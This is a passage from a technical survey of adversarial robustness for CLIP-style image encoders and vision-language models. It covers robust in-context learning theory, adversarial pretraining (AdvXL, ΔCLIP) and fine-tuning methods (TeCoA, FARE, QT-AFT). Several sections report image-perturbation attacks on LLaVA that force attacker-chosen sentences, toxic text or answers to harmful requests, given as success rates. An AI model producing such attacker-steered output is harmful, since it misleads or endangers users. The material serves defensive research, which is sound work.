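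Nguyen and colleagues assume that a new task keeps the pretraining distribution of images and changes only the labels. Measurements by Nern and colleagues suggest that robustness on the new task depends heavily on this assumption. For an adversarially trained ImageNet model, AS was 1.27 on ImageNet, 2.75 on photographs of landscapes and buildings, and 53.2 on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing. Under an attack budget of 1/255, a linear layer on this backbone kept 85.3 percent accuracy on the landscapes and buildings but 0 percent on the clothing, although it classified 87 percent of the unaltered clothing pictures correctly.

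Many developers don't freeze the backbone. On CIFAR-10, the CIFAR-100 model's robust accuracy was 3.9 percent with full fine-tuning, compared with 42.2 percent with linear probing. The ImageNet model's robust accuracy rose from 15.8 percent with linear probing to 38.4 percent with full fine-tuning. The bounds still apply to the fine-tuned network, but fine-tuning changes AS, so a score computed beforehand did not predict the result.

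### A transformer that adapts from examples

Even with a frozen backbone, each task requires training a linear layer. In-context learning avoids this step because the model classifies a new input using labelled examples, called demonstrations, in the prompt, without updating its weights.

Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2025), in *Adversarially Pretrained Transformers May Be Universally Robust In-Context Learners*, showed why this ability to adapt matters. In each of their pretraining tasks, one feature equals the label and the others are only weakly related to it, but the position of the reliable feature varies between tasks. A linear classifier adversarially trained on one task learns to use only that task's reliable feature, which makes it vulnerable on the next task. They proved that an adversarially pretrained single-layer transformer can favour whichever features are reliable in a new task.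 However, their guarantee concerned the average margin of the transformer's predictions, which does not determine its accuracy.

Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, proved a much stronger result. Each task has two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, and its inputs have the form

$$x=y\,U a,\qquad a\sim\mathcal N(\mu,\Sigma)$$

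Here μ is a mean, Σ a covariance matrix, and U a random rotation (possibly with a reflection) that is different for each task. Every task therefore consists of the same two clouds of points, turned to face a new direction. The demonstrations are clean, but an attacker can move the input to be classified by a distance of up to ε√d, where d is the number of features. Pretraining minimises the worst-case loss over T tasks with N demonstrations each:

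$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\max_{\|\Delta\|_2\le\epsilon\sqrt d}\mathcal L\big(y_t\,f(x_t+\Delta;\,\text{demonstrations}_t)\big)$$

The model f is a linear transformer, which omits the softmax used in ordinary attention layers. The theorem assumes that μ is not zero, that Σ is positive definite (noise in every direction), and that the attack is too small to cancel the mean (ε√d < ‖μ‖). The loss must be smooth, decreasing and convex, like the logistic loss. The transformer needs at least r layers, where r is the number of distinct noise levels among the directions that help separate the classes.

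Under these assumptions, the adversarially pretrained model satisfies the following for every rotation U, including those absent from pretraining:

$$\text{error under attack}-\text{lowest possible error under attack}\;\lesssim_{\mathbb P}\;\frac{1}{\sqrt T}+\frac1N$$

The symbol means that, for any chosen level of confidence, the left side is at most a constant times the right. The lowest possible error is that of the best classifier with complete knowledge of the task. With enough pretraining tasks and demonstrations, the transformer's error gets arbitrarily close to this. But the constant can depend on d and the number of layers, so a developer can't use the theorem to determine how many tasks are enough.

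The proof starts by finding the best classifier for a known task. It is linear, and before rotation its weights are

$$h_\tau=(\Sigma+\tau I)^{-1}\mu,\qquad\text{where }\tau\text{ solves}\quad\tau\,\|(\Sigma+\tau I)^{-1}\mu\|_2=\epsilon\sqrt d$$

With no attack, τ is zero, and each independent feature gets its mean divided by its variance. A stronger attack makes τ larger, which reduces the weight on features that are very consistent but small. Suppose one feature has mean 1 and variance 1, and another has mean 0.1 and variance 0.01. If the attacker can move the input by 0.51, then τ is about 1, and Kumano's formulas give:

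| Classifier | Weights | Error on clean inputs | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best without an attack | 1 and 10 | 7.9% | 98.6% |
| Best under attack | 0.50 and 0.10 | 15.4% | 30.9% |

Kumano then shows that a transformer can build these weights from demonstrations. With many demonstrations, the attention layers can in effect compute the task's mean and covariance. L layers can form combinations of μ, Σμ, …, Σ^(L−1)μ, and h_τ is always a combination of the first r of these vectors, so r layers are enough. With N demonstrations, the squared error in the weights is of order 1/N. Near the best classifier, the extra misclassification grows with the square of the error in the weights, which gives the 1/N in the theorem.

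The last step is to show that training finds such weights. Averaged over inputs, the adversarial loss has a single minimum, at a positive multiple of h_τ. A finite number of pretraining tasks gives only an estimate of this average, and the estimation error adds the 1/√T term. The transformer's effective weights are polynomials of limited degree in the entries of U, so if they are accurate for the average rotation, they cannot be badly wrong for a rare one.

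By the same argument, standard pretraining leads to the weights Σ⁻¹μ, which are best when there is no attack. If r is at least 2, these weights point in a different direction from h_τ, and the model's error under attack stays a fixed amount above the lowest possible, even with unlimited tasks and demonstrations. An adversarially pretrained model likewise loses a fixed amount of clean accuracy, which more data cannot restore. When r = 1, the two directions are the same and both gaps disappear.

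In Kumano's simulations with 100 features and 1,000 demonstrations, standard pretraining gave 98.4 percent clean and 45.1 percent robust accuracy, while adversarial pretraining gave 94.0 percent and 77.6 percent. Kumano also tested six-layer transformers with ordinary softmax attention on pairs of image classes absent from pretraining. On Caltech-256, adversarial pretraining raised robust accuracy from 23.8 to 62.4 percent and lowered clean accuracy from 78.0 to 74.6 percent. This suggests that the effect does not depend on linear attention. However, the attacks changed a compressed 512-number description of each image rather than its pixels, so the test is only indirect evidence about pixel attacks on image encoders adversarially pretrained at large scale.

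The theorem's assumptions are much further from practice. Real tasks do not all share one mean and covariance up to a rotation. The theorem also assumes that training reaches the lowest possible loss, which is not guaranteed for a deep network. Kumano proves convergence only for two layers, with r at most 2 and all but one of the weight matrices fixed. An attacker may alter the demonstrations too. *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (2024) found that neither linear transformers nor standard GPT-2-style ones learn by default to resist such attacks.

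### How much data robust learning needs

Kumano also proved that robustness can require more demonstrations. Without an attack, one demonstration is enough to get within a fixed distance of the lowest possible error, but under an attack that can cancel nearly all of the mean, the number needed is proportional to √d. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, had found a similar gap for ordinary training. Their data also came from two Gaussian clouds, with the same amount of noise in every feature, and their classifier's weights were the average of the training examples after flipping the sign of those in the negative class.

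A case with 10,000 features shows where the gap comes from. Suppose each feature has a mean of 1 for the positive class and −1 for the negative class, with noise of standard deviation 5. A classifier built from one training example has very noisy weights, but on a new input the noise mostly cancels out. The score favors the right class by about 10,000 on average, with a standard deviation of about 2,600, so errors are rare. An attacker who can change each feature by 0.25 can use every feature to lower this score, including those whose weights are mostly noise. The attack lowers the score by about 10,200 in total, which makes roughly half of the predictions wrong. Averaging four training examples halves the noise in the weights. The same attack then lowers the score by only about 5,400 and almost never succeeds.

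In general, a number of examples proportional to ε²√d is enough for robustness in this model. Schmidt and colleagues proved that no learning algorithm can do much better, because with fewer than about ε²√d / log d examples, the robust error of any algorithm is close to one half. Image classifiers show a similar pattern. On CIFAR-10, their network fitted nearly all of the training images even under attack, but its robust accuracy on new images was only 47 percent.

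How many more examples robustness requires depends on the kind of data. Schmidt and colleagues also studied features that are always +1 or −1. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to become robust, but a classifier that first rounds every feature to +1 or −1 does not, because rounding removes small changes. So a lower bound for linear models may not hold for a network that can learn such a step.

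Labels turn out to matter less than the number of inputs. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, proved this for the same Gaussian model using self-training, in which a first classifier guesses labels for unlabelled data and a second one trains on the guesses. If n₀ labelled examples are enough for a modest level of ordinary accuracy, the method needs only those labels and

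$$\tilde n\;\ge\;288\,n_0\,\epsilon^2\sqrt{d/n_0}$$

unlabelled examples to bring the expected robust error below 0.1 percent. Many of the guesses can be wrong. Wrong labels weaken the average signal, but as long as clearly more than half are right, the signal remains while the noise averages out. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (2019) showed that even one labelled example can be enough with sufficient unlabelled data.

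Carmon and colleagues then added 500,000 unlabelled images to CIFAR-10 and used the TRADES loss in the second round of training. Robust accuracy was 62.5 percent, compared with 55.4 for TRADES without the extra images. With an ordinary loss and the same extra images, robust accuracy was zero. This makes CLIP's lack of robustness less surprising, because extra data helps when the model is also trained for robustness.

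The unlabelled images in this experiment were chosen to resemble CIFAR-10, but much of a broad pretraining set will be irrelevant to any one task. Carmon and colleagues extended their theorem to the case where only a fraction α of the unlabelled data is relevant. The number of relevant examples needed then grows by a factor of 1/α, and the total by 1/α². If one image in ten is relevant, self-training needs 100 times as many images as it would if all of them were.

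All of these theorems also assume that the set of allowed changes is known. In Kumano's result, the best weights depend on the perturbation budget ε, so a model pretrained for one budget is generally not optimal for another. Schmidt and colleagues proved their gap for ℓ∞ attacks and left other kinds of attack as an open question. Attacks on chatbots usually have no such budget, so these theorems do not cover them.

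## Experiments with adversarial training during pretraining of image encoders

Kumano's theorem covers a simplified transformer and very regular data. The evidence for real image models comes from experiments, which began in 2019 with small networks and 32-by-32-pixel images. The largest experiments now use more than a billion captioned images from the internet.

### From ImageNet to the web

In 2018, Kaiming He and colleagues found that a network trained from scratch for long enough often matched the ordinary accuracy of a pretrained one. Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019), in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, found that pretraining can still improve adversarial robustness. They adversarially trained a network on downsized ImageNet images, then adversarially fine-tuned it for five epochs on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. With an attack budget of 8/255, robust accuracy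 on CIFAR-10 was 57.4 percent, compared with 45.8 percent for adversarial training from scratch. On CIFAR-100 it rose from 24.3 to 33.5 percent. Clean accuracy hardly changed on either dataset.

The gain did not depend on having seen similar objects before. When Hendrycks and colleagues removed 153 classes related to CIFAR-10 from the pretraining data, robust accuracy fell by only about one point. But pretraining with no attacks, or only with attacks aimed at a particular wrong class, did not give substantial robustness. Adversarially training just the last layer of the pretrained network gave 46.6 percent robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, slightly more than training a whole network from scratch. All of these figures come from PGD with 20 steps, and AutoAttack, which did not exist yet, would probably have lowered them.

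Standard adversarial training needs labels, because the attack pushes the model away from a known right answer. Kim, Tack and Hwang (2020) pretrained without labels in *Adversarial Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning*. Their attack alters an image until the network no longer matches it with another version of the same image, and training restores the match. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2020) also pretrained this way in *Robust Pre-Training by Adversarial Contrastive Learning*, then fine-tuned with labels.

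The largest experiments have since used captioned images. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, introduced AdvXL, which uses a frozen CLIP text encoder to turn each web caption into a vector and trains the image encoder to match that vector when the image is attacked. To reduce compute, AdvXL trains for a long first stage on small images with weak attacks, then for a short second stage on full-size images with stronger attacks. In tests on ImageNet, shrinking the first stage's images from 224 to 112 pixels saved 75 percent of the compute and lowered robust accuracy from 54.5 to 52.5 percent. Using one attack step in the first stage worked as well as using three. Without the second stage, robust accuracy was only 39.3 percent.

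These savings made it possible to vary the model, the data and the length of training. The models are vision transformers (ViTs) in three sizes, B (base), L (large) and H (huge). The number after the slash in a model's name is the width in pixels of the patches the model cuts each image into.

| Model | Data besides ImageNet | Images seen in first stage | Compute (10¹⁸ operations) | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD, 4/255) |
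|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | None | 256 million | 5 | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| ViT-L/16 | None | 256 million | 17 | 74.8% | 54.7% |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21K | 256 million | 17 | 75.8% | 56.1% |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21K | 789 million | 34 | 77.2% | 58.3% |
| ViT-L/16 | LAION-400M | 2.56 billion | 88 | 80.5% | 62.2% |
| ViT-H/14 | DataComp-1B | 5.12 billion | 386 | 83.3% | 68.2% |

ImageNet-21K has about 13 million images, ten times as many as the usual ImageNet. Adding it without training for longer raised the ViT-L's robust accuracy by 1.4 points, and training about three times as long added another 2.2. The extra data also increased the benefit of a larger model, with the gain from ViT-L to ViT-H rising from 0.2 points on ImageNet alone to 2.2 points with ImageNet-21K. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) similarly found that the most efficient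 adversarial training on CIFAR-10 increased model size and dataset size at about the same rate.

The largest AdvXL model, with a billion parameters, reached 71.0 percent accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack. The previous best model reached 59.6 percent with about a twelfth of the compute. AdvXL's result is not zero-shot, because its last training stages use ImageNet's labels. Every AdvXL model had adversarial pretraining, and the comparison includes no model with ordinary pretraining on the same web data, so it shows only the value of doing more adversarial pretraining.

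### Double Visual Defense

In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang and colleagues, some of whom also worked on AdvXL, kept the image-text objective throughout, so their encoder, ΔCLIP, can work zero-shot like CLIP.

A text encoder was first pretrained on unaltered data and frozen. The image encoder was then trained adversarially with CLIP's contrastive loss. For each batch, PGD altered the images to match the wrong captions, and the image encoder's weights were updated to restore the right matches.

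The team added a second loss, for generating the caption word by word, after early experiments suggested it improved both clean and robust accuracy.

The images came from DataComp-1B, a set of about 1.3 billion image-caption pairs from the internet. Half of the captions in training were the original ones and half were synthetic. Training had three stages:

| Stage | Image width | PGD steps | Attack budget | Images seen |
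|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 112 pixels | 2 | 4/255 | 5.12 billion |
| 2 | 224 pixels | 3 | 4/255 | 512 million |
| 3 | 336 pixels | 4 | 8/255 | 128 million |

Training took about a week on a TPU v4-512 pod, a large cluster of Google's AI processors. Using small images reduced the compute needed. With 14-pixel patches, a 112-pixel image has 64 patches and a 336-pixel image has 576. Each attack step and each weight update needs a pass through the network and back, so multiplying patches by passes gives a rough estimate of compute. By this estimate, the first stage used about half of the compute even though it covered 89 percent of the images. Running all 5.76 billion images under the third stage's settings would have taken roughly nine times as much compute as the actual training.

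Fine-tuning a pretrained CLIP takes far less compute than adversarial pretraining, which is why most work in this area, including *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026), uses fine-tuning. FARE needs two passes through ImageNet, or about 2.6 million images, while ΔCLIP was trained on more than 2,000 times as many.

Wang and colleagues compared the models zero-shot on 1,000 images per dataset, with an attack budget of 4/255. The table shows the most robust versions of TeCoA and FARE. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy, in percent.

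| Model | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | Stanford Cars | EuroSAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP | 76.6 / 0 | 94.9 / 0 | 79.4 / 0 | 61.4 / 0 |
| TeCoA | 74.9 / 42.5 | 78.4 / 29.7 | 37.8 / 8.5 | 22.5 / 6.5 |
| FARE | 70.8 / 35.4 | 76.3 / 27.2 | 63.8 / 12.7 | 18.2 / 11.1 |
| ΔCLIP | 74.8 / 60.0 | 95.1 / 68.0 | 91.7 / 88.0 | 37.8 / 5.0 |

ΔCLIP's 17.5-point lead on ImageNet is far too large to be sampling error, and TeCoA and FARE were fine-tuned on ImageNet while ΔCLIP was not. The gap is wider on CIFAR-10 and very large on Stanford Cars, a dataset of car models. Wang and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuned models overfit to ImageNet, which would explain why even their clean accuracy falls so much on other datasets. But ΔCLIP does poorly on EuroSAT, a dataset of satellite images, where its clean accuracy is well below CLIP's and its robust accuracy is the lowest of the three robust models.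 The evaluation used only two of AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks, so the full set might lower some of these scores slightly.

### Adversarial instruction tuning

ΔCLIP can also replace CLIP as the image encoder in LLaVA. A small network translates the encoder's features into a form that the language model can take as input. Visual instruction tuning then trains the system on images with questions and answers. Wang and colleagues did this in the ordinary way to get ΔLLaVA. They also made two versions, called Δ²LLaVA, with attacks in the tuning as well:

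$$\min_{\phi}\;\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;-\sum_t \log p_\phi\big(y_t \mid x+\delta,\;y_{<t}\big)$$

Here φ stands for the system's weights, y_t for each token of the right answer, and y_{<t} for the question and earlier tokens. The attack changes the image to make the right answer less likely, and training makes it more likely again. To save compute, the team trained a small set of weights added to the language model instead of all its weights. The version with the larger training budget took about a day and a half on 32 GPUs.

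In the results below, COCO is a captioning score and VQAv2 is the percentage of questions answered correctly. Each cell lists the results on unaltered images, then under attack at 4/255 and 8/255.

| System | COCO | VQAv2 |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA with OpenAI's CLIP | 121.7 / 4.4 / 2.6 | 71.5 / 0.3 / 0.0 |
| LLaVA with TeCoA | 94.0 / 41.1 / 25.0 | 61.8 / 31.3 / 22.4 |
| LLaVA with FARE | 106.8 / 52.8 / 30.4 | 66.4 / 30.5 / 20.7 |
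| ΔLLaVA | 120.1 / 100.1 / 76.4 | 74.8 / 59.6 / 41.1 |
| Δ²LLaVA, tuned at 4/255 | 116.6 / 104.4 / 79.8 | 73.8 / 64.9 / 43.9 |
| Δ²LLaVA, tuned at 8/255 | 108.6 / 95.4 / 81.3 | 69.5 / 61.0 / 52.4 |

Most of the improvement comes with the encoder. At a perturbation size of 4/255, ΔLLaVA scores 47 points higher on captioning than LLaVA with FARE, and adversarial tuning adds at most another four. The tuning helps more against larger perturbations. On VQAv2 at 8/255, it adds 11 points but lowers accuracy on unaltered images by about five.

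Wang and colleagues also tried to make the systems write particular sentences, such as advice to sell one's stocks. At 4/255, the attack never succeeded against any of the robust systems. At 16/255, it succeeded in 65.0 percent of attempts with FARE, 26.7 percent with TeCoA and 3.3 percent with the stronger Δ²LLaVA. Each rate is based on only 60 attempts, and a system that avoids the attacker's sentence may still describe the picture wrongly. At 4/255, where TeCoA never wrote the attacker's sentence, its captions under attack scored an average of 65.2, compared with 107.8 for the stronger Δ²LLaVA.

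The team's attempt at adversarial instruction tuning on a LLaVA with an ordinary CLIP encoder produced a "completely crashed model". Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) measured the same problem in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*. The average captioning score on unaltered images fell from 100.3 to 54.8, and question-answering accuracy fell from 54.5 to 36.5 percent. Under a strong attack at 8/255, both were zero. This is probably because an attacker can change ordinary CLIP's features so much that they contain little information about the picture. The language model then has nothing reliable to learn from and gets worse at using unaltered images too.

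With an adversarially pretrained encoder, the same tuning raised the captioning score under attack from 41.6 to 43.5 and question answering from 25.9 to 30.2 percent, but slightly lowered scores on unaltered images. Malik and colleagues got these results with the image encoder frozen. When they tuned the encoder as well, the captioning score under attack dropped to 35.1. Wang and colleagues updated their encoder at a twentieth of the usual learning rate and still gained robustness, but they did not report a frozen version for comparison. Their tuning might have worked better without those updates.

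### What else differed between the models

Adversarial pretraining may not explain all of ΔCLIP's 17.5-point lead on ImageNet, because ΔCLIP differs from the TeCoA and FARE models in other ways that could have raised its scores. It is a ViT-H/14 that takes 336-pixel images, while they are ViT-L/14s that take 224-pixel images and have about half as many parameters. ΔCLIP was also trained on different images and captions, and its last training stage used a larger attack budget.

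The Stanford Cars results show that training data alone can greatly affect accuracy. OpenCLIP, an ordinary model trained on LAION-400M, correctly classifies 89.6 percent of the unaltered car images, while OpenAI's CLIP of the same size and resolution classifies 77.9 percent. Some of ΔCLIP's advantage on cars probably comes from training on more or better-captioned pictures of them. The team also released a ViT-L/14 version for 224-pixel images, available on Hugging Face as *delta_clip_l14_224*. It would allow a fairer comparison with FARE, but the paper's tables don't include it.

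In *Robust-LLaVA*, Malik, Shamshad and colleagues (2025) tested AdvXL encoders in LLaVA and found similarly large gains. Under attacks with a budget of 4/255, the billion-parameter encoder scored 76.6 on COCO captioning, against 35.1 for FARE. Again the AdvXL encoders were two to three times larger than FARE's. They were also worse at reading text in unaltered pictures, with 24.3 percent accuracy on TextVQA compared with FARE's 33.4. Adding an ordinary CLIP encoder alongside the AdvXL one raised this to 46.2 percent. But under a somewhat weaker attack at 4/255, the addition cut the COCO score from 93.2 to 18.1, because the attacker could exploit the vulnerable CLIP encoder.

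The gains carried over only partly to attacks that use an altered image to provoke toxic text. On 1,200 prompts, LLaVA gave 503 toxic responses with ordinary CLIP, 299 with FARE, 272 with AdvXL's ViT-H and 137 with AdvXL's billion-parameter model. ViT-H did only slightly better than FARE, though its captioning score under attack was about twice as high. The attack budget was 128/255, far larger than any used to train the encoders.

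Malik et al. (2026) come closest to separating the factors. They compared a ViT-L/14 that had adversarial image-text pretraining and no ImageNet fine-tuning with FARE and a related method, Sim-CLIP, both retrained at 336 pixels so that model size and resolution matched. The scores below are averages over two captioning and four question-answering datasets under a strong attack at 8/255.

| Image encoder | Captioning, clean / attacked | Question answering, clean / attacked |
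|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP, ViT-L/14 | 100.3 / 1.1 | 54.5% / 0% |
| FARE, ViT-L/14 | 87.6 / 13.0 | 48.5% / 14.2% |
| Sim-CLIP, ViT-L/14 | 85.6 / 11.2 | 46.4% / 13.1% |
| Adversarially pretrained ViT-L/14 | 96.1 / 41.6 | 51.9% / 25.9% |
| AdvXL ViT-H, with ImageNet fine-tuning | 82.9 / 32.9 | 44.6% / 21.3% |

Model size explains little of the gap. On COCO under attack, the score rose from 17.9 with FARE to 53.1 with the adversarially pretrained ViT-L, and a ViT-H with the same kind of pretraining added only 4.1. Fine-tuning on ImageNet seems to hurt performance, which fits Wang and colleagues' suspicion about overfitting. Without fine-tuning, the ViT-H scored 57.2 on COCO under attack, compared with 43.9 with it, and was twice as accurate at reading text in unaltered pictures.

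Malik and colleagues conclude that large-scale adversarial pretraining on images and text together is the critical factor, and that scale with images alone is not enough. Their evidence gives little support to the second claim. Their main image-only example, a ViT-B/16 adversarially trained on ImageNet, is smaller than the image-text models and was trained on far less data, in addition to having no captions. Testing whether the text is necessary would require a large model adversarially trained on a web-scale set of images without captions.

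They also describe FARE and Sim-CLIP as drop-in replacements for CLIP, whereas the language model was trained with the adversarially pretrained encoders. Part of the gap may therefore come from the language model having had less chance to adapt to FARE.

A cleaner experiment would pretrain two encoders of the same size on the same images and captions, one with attacks throughout and one without. The ordinary encoder would then get adversarial fine-tuning on the same web data, with as much compute as the attacks used in the other run. None of these studies did this, so we can't tell from them whether adversarial training has to happen during pretraining or mainly needs a lot of varied data. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) gives some reason to suspect that it mainly needs the data. It fine-tuned an already pretrained CLIP on web images and captions with the contrastive loss, and the result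 was more robust zero-shot than TeCoA, which uses ImageNet's labels.

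## Experiments with adversarial fine-tuning of image-text encoders

Adversarial fine-tuning starts from a pretrained CLIP model. Schlarmann and colleagues estimate that their version takes about 0.2 percent of the compute needed to train CLIP. The developer usually freezes the text encoder and updates only the image encoder. The resulting model should be robust in zero-shot use, including on kinds of images that the fine-tuning data did not contain.

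### Matching attacked images to class labels

Ordinary adversarial training for classification works badly here. According to *Navigating the Trade-off* (2025), a survey of defences for models like CLIP, it destroys zero-shot ability because it breaks the match between image vectors and text vectors. TeCoA was the first method to keep that match as part of the training goal. It uses the zero-shot captions for ImageNet's classes and minimises

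$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TeCoA}}=\max_{\|z-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;-\log\frac{e^{\cos(\phi(z),\psi(t_y))/\tau}}{\sum_{k}e^{\cos(\phi(z),\psi(t_k))/\tau}}$$

Here z is the attacked version of image x, φ the image encoder, ψ the frozen text encoder, t_k the caption for class k, and y the correct class.

TeCoA lowers accuracy outside ImageNet, as the comparison with ΔCLIP showed. When Schlarmann and colleagues applied it to a ViT-L/14 with a budget of 2/255, clean accuracy rose from 74.9 to 80.2 percent on ImageNet but fell from 79.2 to 51.8 percent on a dataset of flower species. TeCoA's loss depends only on how an image compares with ImageNet's 1,000 captions, so it doesn't rise if the encoder stops distinguishing two car models that share an ImageNet label.

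Training on a single dataset is probably not the main cause of the damage, though. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* reports that when a smaller CLIP was fine-tuned on 100,000 ImageNet images without attacks, its average clean accuracy on 14 other datasets fell only from 62.0 to 60.5 percent. With TeCoA it fell to 51.4 percent. The TeCoA run also used more images and different settings, but most of the extra loss presumably comes from the attacks.

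Schlarmann and colleagues point out another weakness of TeCoA. Its loss uses cosine similarity, which depends only on the directions of vectors, so fine-tuning can change the lengths of the image vectors arbitrarily. This doesn't affect zero-shot classification, but systems such as LLaVA use the encoder's features without normalizing them, and their language models were trained on the original CLIP's features.

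### Staying close to the original features

FARE, the method that Schlarmann and colleagues proposed instead, drops the text altogether. With φ₀ for a frozen copy of the original image encoder, its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{FARE}}=\max_{\|z-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\|\phi(z)-\phi_0(x)\|_2^2$$

FARE fine-tunes CLIP's image encoder so that its features for an attacked image match the original CLIP's features for the unaltered image. This training needs no labels, and if the loss reached zero, the new encoder would produce the same features as the original for unaltered images. A developer can therefore put the new encoder into LLaVA without retraining the language model.

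Schlarmann and colleagues also proved that small changes in the features cannot greatly change an image's similarity to any text t:

$$\big|\cos(\phi(x),\psi(t))-\cos(\phi_0(x),\psi(t))\big|\;\le\;\frac{2}{\|\phi_0(x)\|_2}\,\|\phi(x)-\phi_0(x)\|_2$$

If the original feature vector has length 10 and fine-tuning moves it by 0.5, the image's similarity to a caption can change by at most 0.1. This bound covers every possible caption, unlike TeCoA's loss. But 0.1 is a large change for CLIP, because the similarity between an ImageNet picture and its own label averages only about 0.29.

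The table gives average zero-shot accuracy on 13 datasets, in percent, for the ViT-L/14.

| Model | Training budget | Clean | Robust at 2/255 | Robust at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | None | 73.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA | 2/255 | 60.0 | 43.6 | 27.0 |
| FARE | 2/255 | 67.0 | 43.1 | 20.5 |
| TeCoA | 4/255 | 54.2 | 42.3 | 31.9 |
| FARE | 4/255 | 61.1 | 45.9 | 32.4 |

FARE keeps about seven points more clean accuracy than TeCoA at either training budget. It has no such advantage in robustness, and the version trained at 2/255 does clearly worse than TeCoA against the larger attack.

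The benefit of familiar features is easier to see in LLaVA. It captioned unaltered images better with FARE than with TeCoA, as seen in the comparison with ΔLLaVA. With the encoders trained at 4/255, it also judged whether an object was in the picture more accurately with FARE (an F1 score of 76.3, against 72.2 with TeCoA and 84.5 with CLIP).

The FARE and TeCoA encoders both helped against images designed to make LLaVA answer harmful requests. With ordinary CLIP, an image altered within a perturbation budget of 16/255 raised the number of harmful answers from 12 to 24 out of 40. The number rose from 13 to 15 with FARE and stayed at 14 with TeCoA. At 64/255, it reached 23 with either encoder. Schlarmann and colleagues call the test preliminary because stronger attacks may exist.

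### Detailed captions

Waseda, Sugawara and Echizen (2025), in *Quality Text, Robust Vision*, argue that FARE gives up too much by ignoring language, since attackers usually try to break the match between an image and a text. Their method, QT-AFT, adds a caption term to FARE's loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{QT-AFT}}=\max_{z_1,\dots,z_N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\|\phi(z_i)-\phi_0(x_i)\|_2^2-\lambda\log\frac{e^{\cos(\phi(z_i),\psi(c_i))/\tau}}{\sum_{j}e^{\cos(\phi(z_i),\psi(c_j))/\tau}}\right]$$

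N is the number of images in a batch, c_i is the caption of image i, and λ is a weight set to 10. The images still come from ImageNet, but a captioning model describes each one in up to 50 words.

Using captions changes which image content the training attacks disrupt. An attack with TeCoA's loss lowered images' average similarity to their labels from 0.285 to 0.120, but lowered their similarity to detailed captions only from 0.313 to 0.203. QT-AFT's caption-based attack lowered the similarity to detailed captions to 0.091. Training on images altered by QT-AFT's attack should therefore protect more of an image's content than the one object named in its label.

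With a ViT-B/16 and a perturbation budget of 4/255, robust accuracy under AutoAttack on 16 zero-shot datasets was 21.8 percent for TeCoA, 22.4 percent for FARE and 25.8 percent for QT-AFT. QT-AFT also had slightly higher clean accuracy than FARE (51.6 versus 50.3 percent). To test whether the captions were responsible for the improvement, Waseda and colleagues replaced them with class labels and kept the FARE term. Robust accuracy fell to 23.3 percent, so adding labels to FARE improved it by about one point, while adding captions improved it by more than three.

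With the larger ViT-L/14, FARE had a higher average robust accuracy than QT-AFT, at 25.5 percent against 24.7. This reversal comes from one dataset, PCAM, whose images of tissue samples are labelled by whether they contain a tumour. FARE scored 48.0 percent on PCAM both with and without an attack, which suggests that it predicted the same class for every image. Without PCAM, QT-AFT has the higher average, at 24.3 percent against 23.5.

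Waseda and colleagues also varied the captions themselves:

| Captions used in training | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| Full captions | 51.6% | 25.8% |
| Written by a smaller captioning model | 50.9% | 24.7% |
| Nouns only | 51.1% | 25.6% |
| Without adjectives and adverbs | 51.1% | 24.3% |
| Without nouns | 49.9% | 23.2% |
| Words in random order | 49.9% | 24.0% |

The smaller model's captions were shorter but matched the images about as well, as measured by CLIP, so the amount of detail probably matters. The evidence that particular kinds of word matter is weaker. Captions with only nouns did almost as well as the full ones, although Waseda and colleagues conclude that adjectives and adverbs add robustness, since removing them lowered it by 1.5 points. Nouns seem to matter most overall, except on a dataset of textures with classes such as "striped", where removing them raised robust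 accuracy from 14.6 to 20.8 percent.

*Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* also reports a better balance of clean and robust accuracy when richer descriptions guide the training attacks.

### CLIP's own loss on web data

AdvFLYP, the method in *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, changes the images as well as the text. It trains on one million image-text pairs sampled from LAION-400M, to resemble CLIP's own unpublished training data, and uses CLIP's contrastive loss in both directions:

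$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{AdvFLYP}}=\max_{z_1,\dots,z_N}\;\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}}\big(\{(z_i,c_i)\}_{i=1}^{N}\big)$$

It effectively resumes CLIP's pretraining with adversarial images and a frozen text encoder. Updating the text encoder too lowered the full method's robust accuracy from 37.7 to 33.9 percent.

The full method adds two regularisers, which are extra loss terms that discourage large changes. Let u be the image vector scaled to length one, p the model's probabilities over the captions in the batch, and u₀ and p₀ the same quantities from the original CLIP. For each image, the terms are

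$$R_{\text{feat}}=\|u(z)-u_0(z)\|_2+\|u(z)-u(x)\|_2$$

$$R_{\text{logit}}=\mathrm{KL}\big(p(z)\,\|\,p_0(z)\big)+\mathrm{KL}\big(p(z)\,\|\,p(x)\big)$$

Feature-level regularisation limits any movement of the image vector, while logit-level regularisation limits only movement that changes how closely the image matches the captions. The logit-level term comes from PMG-AFT, the method in *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness* (2024). PMG-AFT combines this term with TeCoA's loss.

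The team tested a ViT-B/32 on 14 datasets, with AutoAttack and a budget of 1/255. These are the averages:

| Model | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
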